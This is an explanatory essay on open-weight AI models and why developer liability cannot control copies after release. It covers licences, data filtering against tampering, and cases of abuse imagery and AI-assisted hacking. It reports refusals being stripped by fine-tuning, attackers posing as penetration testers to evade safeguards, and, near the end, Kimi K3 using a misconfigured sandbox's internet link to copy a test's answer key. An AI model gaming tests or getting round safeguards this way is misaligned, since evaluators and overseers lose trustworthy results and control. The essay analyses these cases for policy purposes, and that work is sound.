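# Open-weight AI models and the limits of holding only their developers liable

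## What are open-weight models, and what is developer liability meant to do?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Examples include Meta's Llama models, the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on without asking the developer, meaning the organisation that trained and released it. Developer liability means legal rules that make that organisation pay when its model harms someone. These rules fit open-weight models awkwardly because the developer no longer controls the copies by the time someone is harmed.

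### Weights, fine-tuning and release

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI model gets its weights through training, which the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The weights start as more or less random numbers. A training program gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model is good at continuing text and at little else. To run the model, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and turns the result back into words.

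Developers then improve this raw model, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer legal questions or to refuse requests for help with making weapons. Trained refusals are one kind of safeguard. Another is a filter, separate from the weights, that screens what users type and what the model answers. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. This leaves the original unchanged and produces a second model, called a derivative model, which may work in a new language or may have lost the original's refusals.

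Most leading models are hosted, which means the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious use, check who its customers are, change the model and cut off users. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but those developers can also revoke access to the fine-tuned version.

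In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights on a host, a site that stores and distributes them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the best-known host. Weights alone are not enough to work with, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for releases that also include the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. Even then, downloading a model is easier than running it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own premises cost $200,000 or more, while a small version of DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal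 computer.

Developers can also choose options between fully open and fully closed release. Under structured access, vetted researchers might receive the weights while the public gets only the hosted version. Under staged release, access widens over time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and holding back the larger ones for fear of misuse. A more recent example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and released the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives a developer time to change its mind before it releases the full weights, but it can't undo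 that release.

People often call all these downloadable models "open source", a term from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body for such software, has written a definition for AI as well. As *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must give "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, though not the data itself. Many releases fall short of that. The developer publishes the weights and keeps back the data and the training code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch, and some licences forbid particular uses. (Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence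 ruled that out.)

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to sorting models into open and closed at all, because an AI system has many components, including data, computing hardware and the people who run it, and each can be more or less open. They also criticize American policy documents for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing. Their objection is a good one for competition or research policy. For liability, however, "open-weight" is a useful term because it names the component that deserves most of the attention. A person needs the weights to run a model or retrain it beyond the developer's reach.

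### Why people value open weights

Researchers want the weights because some questions cannot be answered without them. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, generally requires examining and altering the weights, and an API does not allow that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A local copy also stays the same, so researchers can repeat an experiment months later on the identical model.

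Privacy is one practical reason to use open-weight models, since a hospital that runs one in its own building does not have to send patient records to an outside company. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3.1 matched leading proprietary models at listing possible diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Users give up less capability by choosing open weights than they once did, though estimates of the gap differ. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, while an October 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which Nobel and colleagues cite, put the gap at about three months.

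Open-weight models can also increase competition and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A small firm can build on a model that someone else paid to train. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model for themselves. No supplier can withdraw a copy that a customer already holds. Nobel and colleagues caution, however, that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their position.

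Much of this value goes to people who pay the developer nothing. A liability rule that deters developers from publishing would therefore harm the public more than the developers, which Ramakrishnan uses as a main argument against the stricter kinds of liability.

### From developer to victim

Suppose a firm called Alder trains a model, fine-tunes it to refuse requests for help with hacking, and publishes the weights on a hosting site. Brook, a stranger to Alder, downloads them, retrains the model until the refusals stop, and posts the result under a new name. Crane, who doesn't know how to retrain a model, downloads Brook's version and uses it to write a program that breaks into the control system of a refrigerated warehouse and switches off the cooling. Dunn, who owns the warehouse, loses the stock.

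Alder is the developer and the site is the host. Brook is a modifier, someone who changes a released model. Crane is a deployer, someone who runs a model in a product or for their own purposes. Crane is also the user, because Crane uses the model directly. If Crane had offered Brook's version to other people through a website, those people would be the users. Dunn is the victim and has had no dealings with any of them.

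The step from Brook to Crane matters most in the story. Tse and colleagues observe that a more capable team can strip the safeguards once and release the result for everyone, so people with few resources need not make difficult modifications themselves. Real chains can be longer. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable. If Alder had hosted the model itself instead of releasing the weights, it would have been developer, host and deployer at once, and Crane's requests would have gone through its servers.

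### What liability is for

Dunn's claim would fall under tort law, the branch of law that lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. It could take three forms.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under California's standard jury instructions, for example, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

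Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability for a short list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as keeping a wild animal or storing explosives where people live. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes courts as quite hesitant to add to this list.

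Products liability holds commercial suppliers liable for harm caused by defective products. Some of its rules apply no matter how careful the supplier was, while others come close to negligence, so it is less strict than its reputation suggests. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

Whichever form Dunn's claim takes, people expect liability to serve several purposes, which should be considered separately for open weights. One is compensation, which moves the loss from Dunn to someone else through damages. This requires a defendant whom Dunn can identify, bring to court and collect from, but the defendant need not control the model. Alder could pay Dunn five years after publishing the model, even if it could not change or recall any copy.

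Liability is also meant to make the developer careful before release. A firm that expects to pay damages for harm has a reason to test longer, build stronger safeguards or keep the weights private. Alder has this incentive while it still decides who gets the model. Advance regulation, such as mandatory testing or a licence to release, also aims to influence the developer before release, but officials can enforce it before anyone has suffered harm, whereas Dunn can sue only afterwards.

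The remaining purpose of liability is correction after release, which means getting a dangerous product repaired or taken off the market. Ramakrishnan cites a drug case, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court described the manufacturer's duty as a continuum. It begins with a warning, moves to a stronger warning if the known risks justify one, and ends with taking the drug off the market. A company that faces new claims every month has good reason to strengthen its warnings or withdraw the drug. Once it stops selling, the tablets people already have eventually run out, whereas copies of a model's weights can be used and copied indefinitely. Alder can take down its page and publish a repaired version, but Brook and Crane are free to ignore both.

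### The claim in two forms

Critics of relying on developer liability for open-weight models could be making either of two claims. The stronger claim is that such liability achieves nothing, because it falls on a party that can no longer do anything about the harm. The weaker claim is that liability can affect whether and when a developer releases a model, and how much testing it does first, but cannot control copies of the model after release.

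The strong form of the claim is that liability serves none of its purposes. A single developer that spends an extra month on testing because its lawyers fear a lawsuit would be a counterexample, and so would a single victim who collects damages. To defend the claim, a critic would have to show that developers of open-weight models disregard the threat of damages, or that courts will hardly ever make them pay.

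On the weak form, liability can make developers more careful, and it can provide compensation where the developer has money and a court can reach it, but it cannot provide correction. This form is much harder to refute than the strong one, but it leaves liability a larger role than it may seem to, because some of what a developer does before release stays with every copy. If Alder keeps hazardous material out of the training data, Brook starts with a model that was not trained on it. If the threat of damages led Alder to do this, liability would have shaped every copy without controlling any of them. The size of that role depends on how well such precautions survive retraining, and on whether the prospect of paying someone like Dunn is enough to make a firm like Alder take them.

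## What can a developer still control once the weights are published?

After publishing a model's weights, a developer still controls its own download page, its future models and any copy it runs on its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the ways a company can control a model it hosts, from monitoring use to discontinuing the model, and concludes that the developer loses all of them for a downloaded copy. Weaker substitutes exist for some of these controls.

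### From a hosted model to a downloaded copy

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone else holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can examine requests and answers for patterns of abuse. | The developer sees no requests. It can study only what people post publicly. |
| Rate limits | The developer caps how much each customer can use the model. | The copy holder's hardware sets the only limit. |
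| Revoking access | The developer closes the account. | There is no account to close. |
| Updating safeguards | The developer changes the model or its filters for everyone at once. | The developer can publish a new version, and each copy holder decides whether to install it. |
| Investigating abuse | The developer matches suspicious requests to customer records. | The developer depends on outside evidence. |
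| Shutting down | The developer switches the model off. | The developer can delete its own download page, but existing copies keep working. |

Monitoring matters most, because several other controls depend on it. A company that hosts a model can notice that one account keeps rewording a request the model refused, and can slow the account down, close it or report it. When someone runs the model on private equipment, the developer has no record of these requests. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that investigators may struggle even to establish which model an attacker used.

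Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs instead. Developers can study how people abuse similar hosted models, examine the derivatives that modifiers post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. They can also try to put identifying marks in the weights or the model's output, although modifiers can remove them. Alder, the developer in the earlier example, might learn this way that people were using its model for break-ins, but probably not that Crane was one of them.

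Hosting does not guarantee safety either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that users have found easy ways around the filters on hosted models, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a hosted model's refusals through its own fine-tuning service. The advantage of hosting is that, after a safeguard fails, the developer can discover the trick, block it and cut off whoever used it.

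### A flaw found on day 30

Suppose that 30 days after release, a researcher finds that an innocent-looking request makes Alder's model produce a working program for disabling industrial cooling systems.

If Alder hosts the model, it can block such requests within hours. It can search its records for customers who have already made them, suspend those accounts and warn those who own likely targets. Over the next few weeks it can retrain the model and deploy the repaired version without customers having to do anything. If the repair fails, Alder can switch the model off. It can prevent most of the harm that would have followed, though it can't undo harm from the first 30 days.

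If Alder has published the weights, it can do the same retraining, post the repaired version and delete the old one from its page. It can also publish a warning, but it can't send it to everyone who has a copy, because it has no list of them. Brook built a derivative by fine-tuning the original weights, and would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones to repair it. Crane wants the flaw, so it has no reason to update, and it may learn from the warning that the old version is worth keeping.

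Tse and colleagues argue that fixes to open-weight models work only if people downstream choose to adopt them. Whether they do depends on the kind of flaw. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses wants the fix as much as the developer does, and will install it if it hears about it. After release, a developer can therefore still help prevent accidents by finding faults quickly and publicising the fixes, but it can do very little about people who want to misuse the model.

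OpenAI has been on both sides of this comparison. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models whose weights OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when they wrote, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. Casper and colleagues do not report a comparable defect in gpt-oss-120b. But at that rate, a flaw discovered on day 30 would have a head start of about 3 million downloads. (That is not 3 million users, since one organisation's computers may fetch the same files many times.)

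Some customers choose open weights because the developer cannot alter or disable the model after release. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an analysis of how governments and companies adopt open-weight models, gives the example of a government running gpt-oss on a classified network cut off from the internet, with "no OpenAI relationship and no usage policy to negotiate". If OpenAI could access that network to repair the model, it could also alter the model or turn it off. Keeping the ability to recall a model would therefore remove part of its appeal to these customers.

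### How copies spread

Anyone can post the same files at another address, called a mirror. People also share weights by torrent, sending pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Others publish compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Toh and Jain report that public repositories now hold millions of models, many of them fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals.

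This growth also makes the developer's safety testing less useful, because the developer tested only one set of weights. Toh and Jain argue that the results do not carry over to derivatives, which people can use without anyone repeating the tests. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may unknowingly make it less safe.

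National borders do little to stop published weights from spreading. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy anywhere instantly, and contrasts both with uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. The paper argues that closing access to open-weight models moves the security problem to places where governments see less, and that governments should concentrate on computing hardware instead. Toh and Jain accept the same facts about copying but recommend the opposite, that developers not publish the weights of the most capable systems. Much of this disagreement is about whether someone else would publish an equally capable model anyway. If so, one developer's restraint achieves little, but otherwise it may keep the capability out of circulation for a long time.

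#### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who asked for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, before Meta had decided to release the models to the public, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that by then people could easily get the model through various torrents.

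Users also adapted the models to ordinary hardware. One ran the largest, with 65 billion weights, on a single data-centre processor, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook Pro. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about the leak. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), quotes their complaint that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

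Meta had done roughly what advocates of structured access recommend by choosing the recipients and making them agree to terms, though the senators thought it had done little to vet them. One recipient who broke the terms was enough to defeat the arrangement, and Meta could send takedown requests only to the hosts it could identify.

#### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the company Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, with funding from Stability AI, and that the model had been particularly implicated in producing child abuse imagery. Runway later deleted the model's page on Hugging Face, according to the user ZXC172, whose page offers an archived copy. Another user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, dates the removal to August 2024.

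The deletion broke programs that fetched files from Runway's address, unless the user had already saved a copy. Dhruv Nair explained in a post on Hugging Face that saved copies would still load and that everyone else could point their software at a different address. A user called aki0327 complained in the site's forum that they couldn't see or accept the licence agreement because the page was gone. Another user replied with a link to the same files elsewhere.

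Volunteers had set up that replacement page by 7 September 2024. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million monthly downloads for it in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November, more than a year after Runway had withdrawn the model. By then the model was several generations out of date, and the decline may simply reflect the arrival of better image generators.

Hugging Face could also have removed the replacement, though a host's options are a separate question from a developer's. But when one site removes a model, people often turn to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how, after one host deleted models, users uploaded them to a second under generic names.

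### Why licences do not restore control

A developer can attach conditions to its weights even when it can't supervise the people who use them. A licence sets out what recipients may do with the model, and an acceptable-use policy lists forbidden purposes, such as building weapons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers set such conditions. It draws on the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

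Of the 500 models Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable-use policy. Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow use for nearly any purpose, covered 61.4 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample and mostly carry Apache 2.0. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would still have left most of the 500 models without a policy.

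Where a policy exists, it may not bind anyone. A contract normally requires some form of agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure visitors notice them. Open-source licences avoid this problem because they rely on copyright, which lets the owner permit copying that the law would otherwise forbid. It is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights, because it requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think it rather unlikely that weights qualify, although no court has settled the matter.

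A developer's use policy can also contradict the model's licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and redistribute the material and doesn't restrict the purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software goes further and rules out licences that discriminate between fields of use. A developer that publishes a model under such a licence and then forbids military applications on a separate page is trying to withdraw part of the permission it has already given.

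Developers could fix some of this with better drafting. Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies, licences written specifically for open-weight models, and safety cards that record which other models shaped a release and how it performed in safety tests. These changes would help companies that want to follow the rules and strengthen a developer's case against an identifiable business with something to lose, but they would not help the developer discover violations. Tse and colleagues also observe that use restrictions do not reliably survive when modifiers upload derivatives.

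Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions on their use. Even if Meta proved a breach of its licence and won an order against the people responsible, it would still depend on them to delete their copies. The people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA by torrent had not even clicked to accept Meta's terms.

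### Can developers build safeguards that last?

The developer's remaining option is to build safeguards into the weights themselves, but people who have the weights can remove these safeguards. De Gregorio therefore considers it technically infeasible to require developers to prevent modification. Researchers have mostly tried only to make removal slow and expensive.

#### Training a finished model to resist tampering

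Some researchers train a finished model further to suppress dangerous knowledge in a way meant to survive later fine-tuning. These defences have performed poorly so far. *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, describes a large gap between their claimed and actual performance. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights), but outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred.

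One likely reason is that the model learned the dangerous material before anyone tried to suppress it. Rathi and Radford say a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Later training may hide the knowledge but leave much of it in place, and further training can then bring it back.

#### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. Alder took this precaution in the earlier example, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests how long the protection lasts. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, with the same design but different training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

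Their strict filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a milder filter sent suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. To avoid working with dangerous information, the team tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions whose answers overlap with weapons-related knowledge.

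The filtered models did much worse on these questions than a model trained on all the data, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because many people who modify models have no wish to remove a safeguard.

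O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. None of their defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

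They also concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues put the computing cost of undoing the safeguard at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get. The dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly hazardous material should be harder still to assemble. If they are right, filtering would stop a lone amateur but only delay a team of experts, and the amateur could get the retrained model if anyone on that team posted it.

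#### The contrary result from gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with a weaker version of the same idea. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) checked the effect by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues first trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities. The two models scored about the same on biology, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

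This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Halving the number of biology papers in the training data may still leave most of the important facts in it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their strict filter caught. Casper and colleagues infer that the success of filtering depends on how it is done, and complain that developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. This matters for any legal standard of care, because a developer could truthfully tell a court that it had filtered its training data even if the model it released had learned nearly everything the filter was meant to exclude.

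#### Newer results

More recently, Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. Token filtering also resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training.

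In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, a model trained with only document filtering needed 0.10 million tokens and their model needed 2.09 million, roughly twenty times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better in larger ones. Even so, 2 million tokens is a small amount of text, and in the longest attacks the model's lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

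Results from biology are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues left virus proteins out of the training data for protein language models of up to 3 billion weights. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. Leaving out the data made the models worse at predicting virus proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but Maiwald and colleagues judged that leaving out data was not a durable safeguard against someone with modest resources and the right data. Developers usually release specialised biological models with open weights, so the finding applies to models already in wide use.

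Other researchers want to separate dangerous capabilities from the rest of the model instead of leaving them out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models to store knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in removable modules. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out that subject's data before training. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to vetted laboratories.

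*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a related design in which everyone receives the same weights but only people with a secret key can unlock certain capabilities. The key rearranges some of the weights so that the hidden capabilities work. The experiments are at an early stage, and one of them used Spanish as the hidden capability. The key would also have to stay secret, and Meta was unable to keep LLaMA secret for much more than a week.

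None of these experiments involved a model near the current frontier, but they show that a developer who waits until the model is finished has far weaker options. They also give the developer a useful measure to take before release, the effort needed to undo a safeguard.

#### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing the weights, a developer can also modify the model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a proper assessment of an open-weight release has to include the ways a hostile party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore created versions of the larger model that were as capable as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and kept them private. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means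 to build such a model from scratch.

Overall, the modified versions performed below OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to what attackers could already obtain, because OpenAI could do so little after publication.

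OpenAI's test is sensible, but its result could change over time. OpenAI judged the model against the training methods and rival models of August 2025, and people can apply newer methods and tools to the same weights for as long as copies exist. If a later test came out worse, OpenAI could publish the result but could not withdraw the model.

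## What serious harm has come from released models, and could their developers have stopped it?

The clearest case of serious harm from open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, which people make with modified image generators. In 2026 attackers also used cheap open-weight models to break into companies and government bodies, although in the best-documented case the attacker accessed the model through the developer's own servers. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model. Developers could do very little about any copies that had been downloaded. What they could have done before release differs between imagery and hacking.

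### Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing this material. They draw partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and has it removed. As in the Alder example, modifiers fine-tune a general-purpose model that a company has published, here an image generator, and share the result.

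A developer can do little about a model after releasing it. In 2024 Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model linked to such imagery, by deleting its page, but volunteers soon replaced the page. A court order against Runway would have achieved no more than the deletion did.

Runway had better options before release. Casper and colleagues describe removing abusive images from training data as a widely recognised way to make models safer. Many developers also leave out websites with a lot of adult content, though this is not standard practice. Such filtering makes a modifier's work harder but not impossible, as it does with hazardous biology. The threat of damages might therefore have helped in 2022, when the model's makers were choosing its training data. By 2024 a lawsuit could have compensated victims but not made the copies safer.

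The evidence links the harm to a class of tools, not to particular developers. That is enough to decide policy, but a victim who sued a developer would have to show that its model produced a given image. Prosecuting someone who made or kept the image is easier, because the case does not depend on which model they used.

### Cyberattacks with cheap models

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC largely blamed the spread of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A hacking framework is software that lets a language model operate hacking tools. The user states a goal, the model picks a command, and the framework runs it and returns the result so the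 model can choose the next one. Illegal resellers sell access to hosted models, so closed models also contributed to the rise.

#### Artex

The NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that someone using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Attackers were using it by August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

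The known damage includes the theft of roughly 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. Attackers also compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI first wrote that this gave them access to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts, but the version of its text that Hays Post published six days later in *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

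Artex users must connect it to a model from an outside provider, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The FBI attributes their popularity to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

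DeepSeek's ability to intervene depended on how the attackers reached its models, a detail the FBI's description does not include. If they paid DeepSeek for access, DeepSeek could have examined their requests and closed their accounts. If they paid another company that hosts DeepSeek's weights, only that company could have done this. If they ran the weights themselves, nobody else could have monitored their requests or cut off their access to the model.

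Autumn-27 soon faced much the same problem as the developer of an open-weight model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Autumn-27 denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but by then other people had their own copies and versions. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and defenders, so this is not a count of attackers, but the removal did not stop people from installing the software.

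#### An attacker who used DeepSeek's own servers

The most detailed account of a single attacker comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, connected a DeepSeek model to the open-source framework Hermes Agent and sent it instructions over Telegram.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the model searched for exposed installations of a program called Langflow. It found 84, identified one as vulnerable, and stopped when that installation's settings blocked the attack. It then compared other recently disclosed flaws and chose n8n, a workflow automation tool with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled around 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none was available. The attacker had more success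 with manual attacks, which took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 installations of another program.

The attacker used DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek was the host as well as the developer and could have refused the requests or closed the account. When the attacker apparently tried OpenAI's models, OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI also disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 mentions no arrest or lawsuit.

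This case is weak evidence that developers lose control by publishing weights, because the attacker used a service that DeepSeek still controlled. A liability rule could have pushed DeepSeek to monitor that service, just as it could push any other host. But the rule would have had less effect than it would for a closed model, because an attacker whom DeepSeek cut off could have rented computers and run the published weights. An attacker whom OpenAI cuts off has to find another way into OpenAI's servers or switch to another company's model.

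DeepSeek also had fewer good options before release than the maker of an image generator. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering training data can remove offensive hacking skills without removing those defenders need. Defenders have to understand how an attacker would exploit a flaw in order to repair it, whereas abusive imagery has no comparable legitimate use.

### Models that left their test environments

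In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had escaped a cybersecurity test. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the company was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from other systems. Frontier Security had built the sandbox with software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. Kimi K3 used the connection to reach GitHub, copied the answer key for the test and read the solution from it. It did not break into anyone else's systems.

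AISI disputes parts of this story. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), an AISI representative said that the software had no inherent vulnerability, that Frontier Security's configuration had caused the problem, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims. On either account, Frontier Security could have prevented the escape by blocking the connection. Moonshot might have trained a model less likely to cheat, but it did not run the test.

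Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, drew a broader conclusion, telling Bloomberg that Kimi K3's public availability and lack of guardrails make it "a very good hacking model". The test is poor support for that, since the model took a shortcut through a connection that was already open. Government tests of its hacking ability, described below, are better evidence.

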